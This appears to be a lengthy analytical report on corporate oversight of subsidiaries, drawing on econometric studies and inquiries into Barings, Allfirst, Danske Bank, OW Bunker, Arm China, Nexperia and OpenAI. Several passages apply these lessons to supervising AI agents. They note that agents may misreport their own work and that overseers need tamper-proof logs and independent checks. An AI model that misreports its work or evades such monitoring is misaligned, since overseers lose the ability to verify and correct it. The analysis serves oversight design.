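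Their reasons were mostly practical. One manager did not always follow policy when extending credit to customers, because a competitor might win the deal before headquarters approved an exception. Another was convinced that head office's accountants were thinking only of the short term, so ignored them and built a new facility. "I was willing to be fired," the manager said. Managers were also more likely to act secretly when headquarters had not seriously consulted them. *What are the consequences of initiative-taking in multinational subsidiaries?* (2010) argues that subsidiary managers also have a more political motive, because they want both autonomy from headquarters and influence over others.

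Oversight can cause some of this behaviour. Subsidiaries that miss their targets get more attention from head office, according to the Ivey Business Journal, and their managers may then pursue secret projects to prove that they would do better if left alone. A parent that responds to poor results by supervising more closely may therefore learn less about what the subsidiary is doing. A subsidiary that beats its targets poses a different risk, because it earns trust that can turn into complacency.

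A better-known case is the Scottish subsidiary of NCR, an American maker of business machines. *Subsidiary initiatives to develop new markets*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how the head of the Dundee plant wanted to make it the group's centre for cash machines. Headquarters in Ohio resisted, but he kept working with people there while sponsoring independent research in Dundee. Five years later the subsidiary won responsibility for NCR's cash-machine business worldwide, and the following year its market share passed IBM's and Diebold's.

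Stories like these show that disobedience can be profitable, but not how often it is. Managers are more willing to talk about a rule they broke successfully than about one that lost the company a fortune, and some failures never come to light. Suppose that an unapproved project has a 90% chance of earning $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $20 million. Each project loses $1.1 million on average, yet there is about a one-in-three chance that ten in a row will all succeed. A researcher who met the managers behind those ten would form a very favourable view of unapproved projects. Interviews are also unlikely to reveal the largest loss a subsidiary can cause, and the size of that loss limits how much independence a parent can safely allow.

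### Better-protected parents and dirtier plants

The studies of flights examine changes in how easily a parent could watch its plants, while a natural experiment in American environmental law changed how much the parent had to lose.

Before 1998, US federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, disagreed about when a parent had to pay to clean up a toxic site left by its insolvent subsidiary. Some held a parent responsible if it controlled the subsidiary or merely could have, while others almost never held a parent responsible. In June 1998 the Supreme Court imposed a narrow rule of liability on the whole country in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Parents with plants in the stricter regions suddenly had much better protection, while little changed elsewhere.

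Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two sets of plants from 1994 to 2003, using the amounts of each toxic chemical that plants must report to the government. Their sample covered 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main comparison was between plants in the formerly strict regions and plants in the other regions that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. This makes it hard to attribute the result to a badly run company or to one industry's bad year.

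In the five years after the ruling, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants, and about 17% more if the parent was listed on the stock market. These plants became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production process to cut pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, continued as before. The plants did not produce more or employ more people.

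Several further checks support the explanation that parents were responding to their lower liability:

- Plants without a parent company, which had no reason to care about the ruling, did not pollute more.
- The increase occurred mainly at subsidiaries in poor financial health, where the parent was most likely to have faced a bill it could now avoid.
- It was also larger where executives' pay rewarded them for risk.
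- Share prices of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing, though not when the court announced its decision.

The estimated percentages depend partly on how a researcher handles zeros, because in nearly 85% of the observations a plant released none of the chemical into the ground. Akey and Appel tried a different method and found no material change. The data also rely on plants reporting their own emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency may also have become less keen to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency once it could no longer expect the parent to pay, so weaker enforcement could account for some of the increase.

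Even so, this is the clearest evidence in the field that the last condition of meaningful oversight, having reason to act, matters independently of the others. The ruling left parents with less to gain from paying for clean production, but it didn't change what they knew about their plants or their power over them. They could still approve equipment and appoint directors, as they had in 1997. The proportion of subsidiaries with a high risk of paying their bills late also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%.

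### More subsidiaries where courts protect the parent

Parents can also increase their protection by dividing a business among more companies. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023), in *Managing risk in corporate groups*, tested whether parents do this more where the law makes it worthwhile. They worked with legal scholars at Duke University to score 16 countries from 0 to 5 on how readily courts make one company in a group pay another's debts. Britain scored lowest, at 1.3, and Germany highest, at 3.93. They then counted subsidiaries in 931,018 corporate groups between 2002 and 2014.

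For a given amount of revenue, corporate groups had about 16% fewer subsidiaries in Germany than in Britain. This pattern also appeared when comparing a single group's operations across countries, so it isn't just that British groups differ from German ones. The difference was about a fifth larger in industries whose revenues were most likely to collapse, where a parent has most use for a legal barrier.

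Groups in countries with weaker liability also gave their subsidiaries more freedom. Using a survey of factory managers, Belenzon and colleagues estimate that a typical subsidiary in Britain could invest $166,000 more without permission from headquarters than one in Germany. But that figure includes the sample average of about $68,000, so the difference is nearer $98,000. Either way, parents that can safely abandon a subsidiary seem to supervise it less. Groups in the countries with weaker liability grew faster on average, but revenue fell by more than half in a year at 10% of them, compared with 7% elsewhere.

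This evidence is weaker than the sample of nearly a million groups suggests, because the legal score varies only between 16 countries, which also differ in tax, culture and banking. The researchers also had to choose how to weight the score's elements. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi presented the link between having more subsidiaries and growing faster as causal in an earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm* (2018), but in 2023 they described their results as "largely correlational".

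Belenzon and colleagues' most persuasive test uses the April 2010 explosion at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting oil spill eventually cost BP more than $65 billion, and every oil company could see what one accident might do to its owner. The test compared 1,142 groups in oil and gas with about 287,000 in other industries. The two had followed similar trends before the spill, but five years later the number of subsidiaries in oil and gas had grown by 22% relative to the others. The figure was 36% in countries where courts tend to protect the parent and 14% in countries where they do not. Oil companies had other reasons to reorganise in those years, but those reasons do not easily explain why the growth was larger where courts tend to protect the parent.

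Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups to see where the groups put their most polluting work (Strategic Management Society, *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, 2024). Only 6% of the sites did highly polluting work, and most of these were several layers of ownership below the parent. Each additional layer was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Where the parent's home state had weak environmental rules, a highly polluting site was almost as likely to belong to the parent as to a low-level subsidiary, but where the rules were strict, the likelihood of finding one rose with each layer below the parent.

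Bansal's explanation is that more layers make it harder to prove that the parent took part and "easier to justify its ignorance". If this is right, some parents arrange not to know. There may also be more innocent reasons. Groups often grow by buying other companies, and an old chemical works may sit at the bottom of the structure because it came with a purchase. Lee and Bansal accept that the association doesn't prove intent. But it is a reason to be cautious about treating every uninformed parent as a victim of its subsidiary, because not knowing can help protect a parent from liability.

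### From yearly figures to decisions made in seconds

This evidence covers the four conditions unevenly. It is good on whether overseers learn of problems and whether they have reason to act, because flights changed the first and court rulings changed the second separately. None of the studies measures whether headquarters can judge what it learns. Giroud's count of headquarters staff comes closest, but it includes secretaries and doesn't measure expertise. Evidence on whether orders take effect is mostly indirect. The Brazilian firms could evidently close branches, and efficient lead banks tended to have efficient affiliates, but subsidiaries refuse orders outright too rarely for it to show up in an average.

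"In time" is also a loose standard in these studies. The fastest response in any of the flight studies appeared after about six months, and most of the data are annual. Annual figures cannot show whether an overseer could have stopped a particular decision, and they would record a loss that took four minutes the same way as one that built up over a year.

Distance should matter much less for AI agents than for factories, since a company can read an agent's log from anywhere. But there is no similar technical fix for the shortage of attention at headquarters. New air routes had twice the effect on investment where headquarters had few staff per plant, and a firm that adds agents faster than supervisors will become more like those firms.

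Giroud could not observe why better access improved the factories, so it is unclear whether it would also improve the work of AI agents. If headquarters learned more about the plants and corrected mistakes, the finding may carry over. It may not if the plants improved because managers who expected a visit took more care, since an agent has no job to lose. The pollution results depend less on whether people or AI agents run the operations, because the incentive that changed was the parent's. A company that puts its AI agents in a thinly funded subsidiary would have the same reason to spend less on safeguards as the owners of those chemical plants.

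## Official inquiries into subsidiaries that hid what they did

After a large corporate failure, investigators can read memos and interview managers to find out what a head office knew in a particular week and what it did next, which annual statistics don't show. Detailed inquiries exist for three banks whose distant units hid losses or suspicious customers: Barings, Allied Irish Banks and Danske Bank. The evidence on a fourth company, the Danish ship-fuel supplier OW Bunker, is thinner and comes mostly from court rulings and press reports.

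### Barings: cash on request

Barings was a British merchant bank more than 230 years old. In 1992 it sent a trader, Nick Leeson, to run its subsidiary Barings Futures Singapore, which traded futures. These are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Leeson had permission only for arbitrage, which meant buying futures on the Singapore or the Osaka exchange and selling nearly identical ones on the other when the prices differed. A loss on one exchange would come with a gain on the other, so Barings thought the business carried almost no risk. Leeson was instead betting on the direction of Japanese markets and hiding his losses in an account numbered 88888. He could do this because he also ran the back office, the staff who record and settle trades.

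The official inquiry produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister, summarised it for Parliament on the day it was published. He said the hidden losses had grown from more than £20 million by the end of 1993 to more than £200 million a year later and £827 million after the collapse on 26 February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). A quarter of the loss arose on a single day, and the total far exceeded the whole group's capital of about £350 million.

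Barings owned the Singapore office and was entitled to its records, and it already held much of what it needed. Singapore's own inquiry found that the group's securities company received daily details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades, according to Risk.net's *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. A margin call is a demand for a further deposit, usually because a position has lost money. Senior managers found account 88888 within hours of Leeson's disappearance, The Independent reported from the same inquiry.

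Until then, managers in London had paid more attention to Leeson's reported profits. Dubow (2020), in *2020 hindsight*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, puts these at 10% of the group's profits for 1994. London kept sending Leeson cash, a total of £221 million by the end of 1994 and £742 million by the time the bank collapsed, although profitable arbitrage should not have needed ever more money. Nobody compared his requests with his trading positions. Managers seem to have believed that they were lending over £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million as security, but the credit committee never reviewed these loans.

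Barings received several warnings in its last seven months:

- In August 1994, its internal auditors said that Leeson should stop running the back office. The Singapore managers replied that he had stopped. According to Dubow, he hadn't, and nobody checked.
- On 11 January 1995, an audit official at the Singapore exchange complained that Barings could not explain a $100 million shortfall in account 88888 while Leeson was away, according to The Independent.
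- The same month, the subsidiary's outside auditors found a discrepancy of 7.7 billion yen, about $80 million. Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* describes how they went two weeks without a satisfactory explanation from him.
- On 13 February, Barings' head of group risk control dismissed a discrepancy of about that size as an "operational error" at a meeting of the management committee. The bank collapsed 13 days later.

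Leeson nominally reported to several managers, but none of them accepted responsibility for him at any time in 1994. Few of the people running Barings understood futures and options well. They also had reasons to leave him alone. According to The Independent, the auditors who objected to his two jobs also warned that the subsidiary's profits would shrink faster if a competitor hired him. The group's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. Including that year's hidden losses of £185 million would have turned that profit into a loss of £83 million.

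A limit set in advance might have helped. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure above 25% of their capital. The Bank informally relaxed this rule for Barings in 1993 and took almost two years to restore it, though the inquiry could not determine whether the delay contributed to the collapse. The Dutch bank ING took over what was left, and courts later disqualified several Barings executives from serving as directors.

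### Allfirst: the trusted treasurer

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) took full ownership of a Maryland bank, later renamed Allfirst, in 1989. It chose to manage the bank with a "light hand" because it thought most foreign banks had failed in America by giving their subsidiaries too little independence. AIB made an exception for Allfirst's treasury, which managed the bank's funding and trading. It appointed one of its own senior executives, David Cronin, as treasurer, partly to monitor its investment.

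The main account of what followed is the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), by Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. It is known as the Ludwig report after Eugene Ludwig, the former US bank regulator who led the investigation. Cronin formally answered to Allfirst's management in Baltimore but took important questions to AIB in Dublin first. Each side thought the other was supervising him. AIB's internal auditors had no mandate to examine Allfirst's businesses, although AIB, as sole owner, could have given them one.

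John Rusnak, one of Cronin's currency traders, began to lose heavily around 1997 and hid the losses by recording fake option trades. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a certain date, and the buyer pays the seller a premium for it. Suppose Rusnak recorded selling a bank an option that expired the same day, and buying one from the same bank that expired a month later, each for a premium of $10 million. The premiums cancelled out, so no money moved. By the next day the first option was gone from the books, but the second remained as an asset apparently worth $10 million. The back office was supposed to confirm every trade with the other party, but the employee responsible skipped these pairs because they involved no net payment and he would have had to call the supposed counterparties in Asia at night.

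Other checks also relied on information from Rusnak. His main risk limit was based on value at risk, a statistical estimate of how much his positions might lose. The employee who calculated it used a spreadsheet that took data from Rusnak's computer, where Rusnak entered false trades on 52 of the 58 days that investigators later sampled. The exchange rates used to value his trades also came through his computer. A risk analyst noted in July 2000 that this was "a failed procedure", and a colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. The bank took fourteen months to fix the problem. Rusnak had already taken advantage of it, but the bank never checked whether he had.

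In August 2000, internal auditors tested a sample of 25 trades. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were fake, so testing a second option would have raised the chance of finding a fake from about 50% to 75%.

Two outside warnings went directly to AIB in Dublin. In March 2000, Citibank asked AIB's group treasurer whether Allfirst could cover a settlement of more than $1 billion. He said it could and had one of his staff look into it. Allfirst's risk assessors explained, correctly, that Citibank owed Allfirst even more at the same settlement. Nobody asked why a small trading desk had positions that large. In May 2001, a market source told AIB that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily, and AIB's chief executive called Cronin. Cronin replied that nothing unusual had happened in the past two weeks and that turnover averaged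 $159 million a day, which satisfied AIB. From mid-June, Cronin received daily reports that sometimes showed turnover of nearly $4 billion, but Rusnak kept trading until the following January.

The fraud was discovered because a back-office supervisor noticed unconfirmed trades on an employee's desk. When the employee finally called the Asian banks one night in January 2002, they said they had no such options on their books or did not trade them at all. Rusnak produced forged confirmations and threatened to resign. His manager warned that if Rusnak left, the lost profits would force job cuts in the back office. A few days later, Rusnak failed to appear for work.

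AIB survived the loss, which came to $691.2 million. Bushe reported in the Irish Echo that AIB dismissed six senior managers at Allfirst, while its board rejected resignation offers from AIB's own chairman and chief executive.

### Danske Bank: a branch instead of a subsidiary

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, gained an Estonian subsidiary when it bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007. In 2008 it turned the subsidiary into a branch, which gave up limited liability and left no separate company between Danske's board and the Estonian managers. This change should have solved much of the problem if separate legal status were the main reason parents lose control.

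Danske Bank turned its Estonian subsidiary into a branch in 2008, but the branch stayed outside the group's usual monitoring of customers and payments, according to *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the law firm Bruun & Hjejle wrote for Danske. This was because Danske dropped a plan that year to move its Baltic operations onto the group's computer systems, which it thought would cost too much and take too many resources. Many of the branch's documents were in Estonian or Russian, and most presentations to management about the branch included little or nothing about its riskiest customers.

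These customers lived or had their businesses outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet countries. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion flowed through their accounts. By September 2018, investigators had examined about 6,200 customers and considered the vast majority suspicious. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but did not estimate how much.

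Danske had received a serious warning in 2007. Estonia's financial regulator had criticised the Estonian unit after an inspection, and Russia's central bank passed on information, through Denmark's financial regulator (the Danish FSA), about possible tax evasion and money laundering of "billions of rubles monthly". The Danish FSA asked Danske's chief auditor and its head of legal affairs, who was also responsible for preventing money laundering. Both said there was no problem. The Danish FSA passed their answer on to the Estonian regulator, and took into account that Estonia already knew about the issue.

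For years, managers at Danske Bank's headquarters believed that good local procedures offset the risk these customers posed. They realised they were wrong in early 2014, after reports from a whistleblower and the group's internal auditors, but the bank took until the end of 2015 to close the business, and a few accounts remained into 2016. Danske has since admitted that it reacted "too late and too slowly". In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

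The Danske case is imperfect evidence about the effects of legal separation, because the problem began while the Estonian bank was still a subsidiary and nobody can say how Danske would have behaved if it had remained one. Unlike in the Barings and Allfirst cases, no single trader caused the problem. Bruun & Hjejle found some suspicious activity by 42 employees and agents, but headquarters would have understood little about the branch even if all of them had been honest.

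### OW Bunker: losses in Singapore and at headquarters

OW Bunker joined the Danish stock market in March 2014 at a value of about $1 billion and filed for bankruptcy that November. Shortly before filing, it announced that a suspected fraud at its Singapore subsidiary, Dynamic Oil Trading, might cost $125 million. Manifold Times' *OW Bunker verdict* (2018) reports that the subsidiary had far exceeded a $10 million credit limit for one trading partner, and that much of the excess had never entered the group's accounts. The group's chairman said the board had been "extremely surprised" and had never approved credit on that scale, according to Splash247's *OW board in the dark over Dynamic's dealings*.

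The subsidiary's finance staff did warn about the problem. In 2019 a Danish appeal court found that the subsidiary's chief executive, Lars Møller, had continually heard about it, failed to react and misled the group's management, according to Manifold Times' *OW Bunker High Court explains reviewed judgement of Lars Moller*. The court increased his prison sentence from eighteen months to five years. His motive is less clear than Rusnak's. The lower court had found that he did not act to benefit himself or anyone else, according to Maritime Professional's *Former OW Bunker Manager Gets 18 Months in Jail*.

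Poor governance in a subsidiary was only part of the reason OW Bunker collapsed, although Mak (2016), in *Corporate Governance Case Studies*, presents the case as an example of how it can bring down an entire group. Headquarters in Denmark had itself lost almost $300 million on contracts meant to manage price risk, more than twice the suspected loss in Singapore.

Responsibility within the group was still in dispute more than eleven years later. Prosecutors cleared the parent's management of criminal wrongdoing in 2017. But DK Havenergi's *Former CFO appeals damages verdict in huge OW Bunker case* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Danish court ordered the group's former finance chief and Møller to pay a total of 200 million kroner in damages. Both appealed, and Møller's lawyer objected, among other things, that the court had let several other defendants off, according to the article.

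### What the cases have in common

In each case, head office relied on information from the people it was supposed to check. Leeson controlled the records of his own trades, Rusnak supplied figures for his own risk limit, and Møller decided what his superiors heard about his largest debtor. Higher up, AIB asked Cronin whether his own department had a problem, and the Danish regulator asked the Danske executive responsible for preventing money laundering whether the bank was preventing it. The phone calls to Asia worked because the people who answered had no connection with Rusnak.

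AI agents create a similar risk if their supervisors rely on the agents' own summaries of their work. Logs kept by separate software that the agents can't change, bank statements and customer confirmations would be better evidence. An agent's report that it has carried out a correction also needs checking, since Barings accepted a report like that from Singapore. But independent records help only if someone reads them, and the daily margin data didn't help Barings.

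High profits are a less consistent warning sign. At Barings they made Leeson's superiors reluctant to question him. Danske set aside little capital for its foreign customers because it took hardly any credit risk with them, so even modest profits would have looked like a good return on that capital. At Allfirst, currency trading got little attention because it seemed small, with budgeted revenue of $1 million to $2 million a year. A rule to watch the most profitable units closely would have caught Leeson but probably not Rusnak. It is better to check whether a unit's figures make sense together. Leeson's profits were too high for supposedly riskless trades, and Rusnak's turnover was enormous for such a small business.

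Confused reporting lines mattered most at Barings and Allfirst. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz concluded that it made little difference whether Allfirst's treasury answered to Baltimore or directly to Dublin, as long as everyone knew which. Responsibility for following up warnings was also unclear. When Rusnak once exceeded a $100 million credit limit by $86 million, two departments reported it, but each thought the other was supposed to investigate.

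The table shows how long a warning could go without effective action.

| Case | Early warning to the parent | Hidden loss at about that time | Time until the parent understood | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Internal audit, August 1994 | Between £20 million and just over £200 million | 6 months | £927 million |
| Allfirst | Citibank's question, March 2000 | Between $90 million and $301 million | 23 months | $691 million |
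| Danske Bank | Information from Russia, 2007 | Not a trading loss | About 7 years | About $2 billion forfeited in the US |
| OW Bunker | None known | Unknown | Not applicable | At least $125 million suspected in Singapore |

If Barings had discovered its losses at the end of 1994, it might have survived. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that supervisors could not expect regular statistical reports to give early warning of trading losses and should instead examine how a bank measures and controls its risks.

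### The trouble with studying failures

Inquiries begin with a disaster, so they don't measure how often the same arrangements work. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 similar groups suffered a disaster, and that 8 of those 10 had confused reporting lines. Whether this is alarming depends on how common such lines are. If 300 of the 1,000 groups had them, the disaster rate was 2.7% with confused lines and 0.3% without. If 800 had them, the rate was 1% either way, and confused lines made no difference. An inquiry into one of the disasters can't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't examine the 990 groups that had none.

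Some of these arrangements appear to have been ordinary. The Ludwig report described Allfirst's way of reporting risks to those above Cronin as not uncommon for banks of its kind. A regulator had earlier raised several specific concerns about currency trading there but had generally considered risk management of trading strong. Dual reporting lines are also common in large groups, and most of those groups have not had one trader cause a loss as large as Allfirst's $691 million.

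Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Clarke told Parliament that those responsible had never imagined they might be playing a small part in such a huge deception. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* pointed out that the amounts in the January 1995 warnings were only fractions of the real losses. Managers also receive queries about large payments and accounting differences that turn out to be harmless. Inquiries rarely count these, so nobody can tell from the reports how many false alarms a head office would have to investigate to catch one fraud like Leeson's.

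The investigators also had incomplete evidence. Leeson declined to cooperate with the British inquiry, and legal obstacles kept it from obtaining some of the documents it wanted from Singapore. Ludwig's team had 30 days, could not compel witnesses and did not interview Rusnak. AIB and Danske also commissioned the reports on themselves, and a board in that position may prefer a report that blames an exceptional criminal. AIB's report did call Rusnak "unusually clever and devious", but it also criticised senior managers in Baltimore and Dublin. Bruun & Hjejle's report for Danske found that every control function had failed, including those at headquarters.

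These limits matter less for explaining how a particular failure happened. One night of phone calls exposed a fraud that had probably lasted more than four years. Even without a comparison with other banks, that is good evidence that the same calls would have exposed it earlier.

Inquiries also miss the frauds that nobody discovers. In early February 1995, Leeson briefly won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. Rusnak recovered some of his losses in late 1999 and reduced his fake options. With better luck, either might have closed his hidden positions and kept his reputation as a skilled trader, while his bank went on trusting controls that didn't work. The number of disasters therefore understates how often parents lose control of subsidiaries, though most subsidiaries with similar weaknesses may never cause one.

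## Subsidiaries that openly refused to obey

At Barings and Allfirst, head office gave no order to stop because it did not know there was anything to stop. At Arm China, the chipmaker Nexperia and ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, the people at the top did know and gave an order, but it failed in public.

### Arm China: a dismissed chief executive with the company seal

In 2018 Arm, a British chip designer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary to a group of investors for $775 million. The resulting venture, Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to customers in China. Arm kept only a minority of the shares, but in June 2020 its main Chinese partner, the investment firm Hopu, agreed with it that the chief executive, Allen Wu, should be removed. They accused Wu of a conflict of interest over an investment business he had set up, and the board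 voted seven to one to dismiss him.

Wu stayed for almost two more years. He held the company seal, a stamp that makes a document binding on a Chinese company. The official register still listed him as the legal representative, the person entitled to act in the company's name. Under his direction, Arm China announced that he remained chief executive and continued doing business.

Arm could have pressured him by withholding its designs, but that would have hurt its own sales. Arm China accounted for 24% of Arm's revenue in the last financial year before Arm's 2023 stock market listing, according to the prospectus.

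The standoff ended in April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative and two co-chief executives took over. But Arm did not regain control. By then it had moved its shares in Arm China to a company controlled by SoftBank and kept only a small indirect interest. Arm warned investors in its prospectus that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations.

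### Nexperia: control lost at two levels

Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, sells more than 110 billion simple chips a year, many of them to carmakers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owns Nexperia through a Hong Kong holding company called Yuching, and Nexperia owns subsidiaries in China. Since October 2025, Wingtech has not controlled Nexperia's headquarters, and the headquarters has not controlled the Chinese subsidiaries.

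Wingtech lost control of Nexperia first. In late September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, because it feared that technology, money and production equipment would move abroad. The next day, members of Nexperia's board went to the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, alleging that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was favouring affiliated Chinese companies at Nexperia's expense. According to the law firm CMS, the court suspended Zhang the same day, appointed an independent director and placed Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

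Wingtech still owns the shares but can no longer use them to outvote anyone. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court left the holding company a single share so that it could attend meetings and see shareholder information. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025, arguing among other things that the judges had acted without hearing its side, Just Auto reported. The government suspended its own order that month, but a correction to Calatayud and Kirby (2025), *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, clarified that this did not affect the court's measures.

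Nexperia's Dutch headquarters lost control of the Chinese subsidiaries within weeks. From 4 October, China banned Nexperia from exporting certain goods. Later that month, the Chinese business told staff they could refuse any outside instruction its legal representative had not authorised, even one sent through Outlook or Teams, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. When headquarters dismissed a sales executive, the Chinese business rejected the order as a breach of local labour law, according to 3DTested's *Nexperia China snubs Dutch HQ amid spat that threatens automotive production*. Headquarters' mid-November statement, *Update on company developments* (2025), accused local managers of refusing to pay for materials, taking the subsidiaries' seals and telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts.

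Digitimes reported that the local managers described their company as an independent legal entity and promised that production and pay would continue. They could also say that they were loyal to the group's ultimate owner. The officials the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia now say that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries. If so, the managers did obey a parent company, and whether they were disobedient depends on which country's courts one follows.

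Each side held half of the production process. Nexperia makes wafers, the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. A plant in Dongguan, in southern China, assembled and tested the chips. It accounted for about 70% of shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Then the Chinese business stopped getting wafers from Europe. Headquarters blames local managers for not accepting deliveries on normal commercial terms, while China's commerce ministry blames the Dutch side for the disruption.

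The break in supplies did not bring the Chinese business back under control. It began looking for Chinese wafers in the last quarter of 2025, had started early production by July and August 2026, and expected to supply its three main product lines entirely from within China by the end of the year. Headquarters has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and each side has therefore needed about a year to learn to operate without the other.

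Meanwhile, they have fought in the courts of both countries:

- In February 2026, after Zhang's lawyers had portrayed him as steering Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation of the company. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and it kept its earlier measures in place.
- In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan.
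- In August, a court in Dongguan froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets until August 2029, including Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Nexperia (2026) replied that it had no control over those companies anyway.
- On 2 November, a court in The Hague barred the Chinese business from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports. Wingtech received an order from the Dongguan court the same day that barred the sale of shares in Nexperia and of some of its intellectual property.
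- On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China within seven days. One was a demand for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Fines can reach €300 million in total.

Wingtech says it will appeal the latest ruling, which it considers baseless and without legal effect in China. It has also warned that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). If Wingtech is right, a manager in Dongguan who followed the Dutch court could be breaking Chinese law.

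The two sides also disagree about what the court-appointed officials want. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep Nexperia's Chinese business and let outside investors take control of the rest. It calls this expropriation driven by discrimination, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or divide Nexperia, Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. But they say that returning control to Wingtech could make it hard for Nexperia to keep operating, because of export controls in several countries.

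After losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, Nexperia removed them from its accounts as of 1 October 2025 and reported $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The losses included a $448 million write-down of goodwill (the premium a company pays over the value of the assets when it buys a business) and a $308.3 million loss on removing the subsidiaries. Other write-downs and exceptional items made up the remaining $424 million or so. Nexperia's operating profit that year was about $414 million before one-off items, so the losses equaled almost three years of profit at that level. The company published these results almost eleven months after the year ended.

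Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year. In December, fourteen months into the standoff, Wingtech still had not regained its votes in Nexperia, nor had Nexperia regained control of its Chinese subsidiaries.

### OpenAI: a dismissal that lasted five days

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board kept full legal control of it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, and that by the next day investors and employees were pressing the board to bring both men back.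 The board instead named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive on 19 November.

On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and then resigned. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

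Unlike Wu, Altman left when the board told him to, but the board could not accept the consequences. OpenAI couldn't build its models without its researchers and engineers, who were free to leave and had somewhere else to work.

The employees thought the board had made a serious mistake, and they may have been right. The board gave the public little explanation, and it might have kept more of the staff on its side with better reasons. But employees could make the same threat over a well-founded dismissal if enough of them disagreed with it or stood to lose money.

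### Does the nonprofit control OpenAI now?

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It had dropped that part of the plan by May 2025, when it told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would remain in control (OpenAI, 2025).

The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to the conference slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%. The slides describe the arrangement as "untested machinery".

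The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object on certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

- Only the Foundation may appoint the company's directors, and it can also dismiss them.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
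- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

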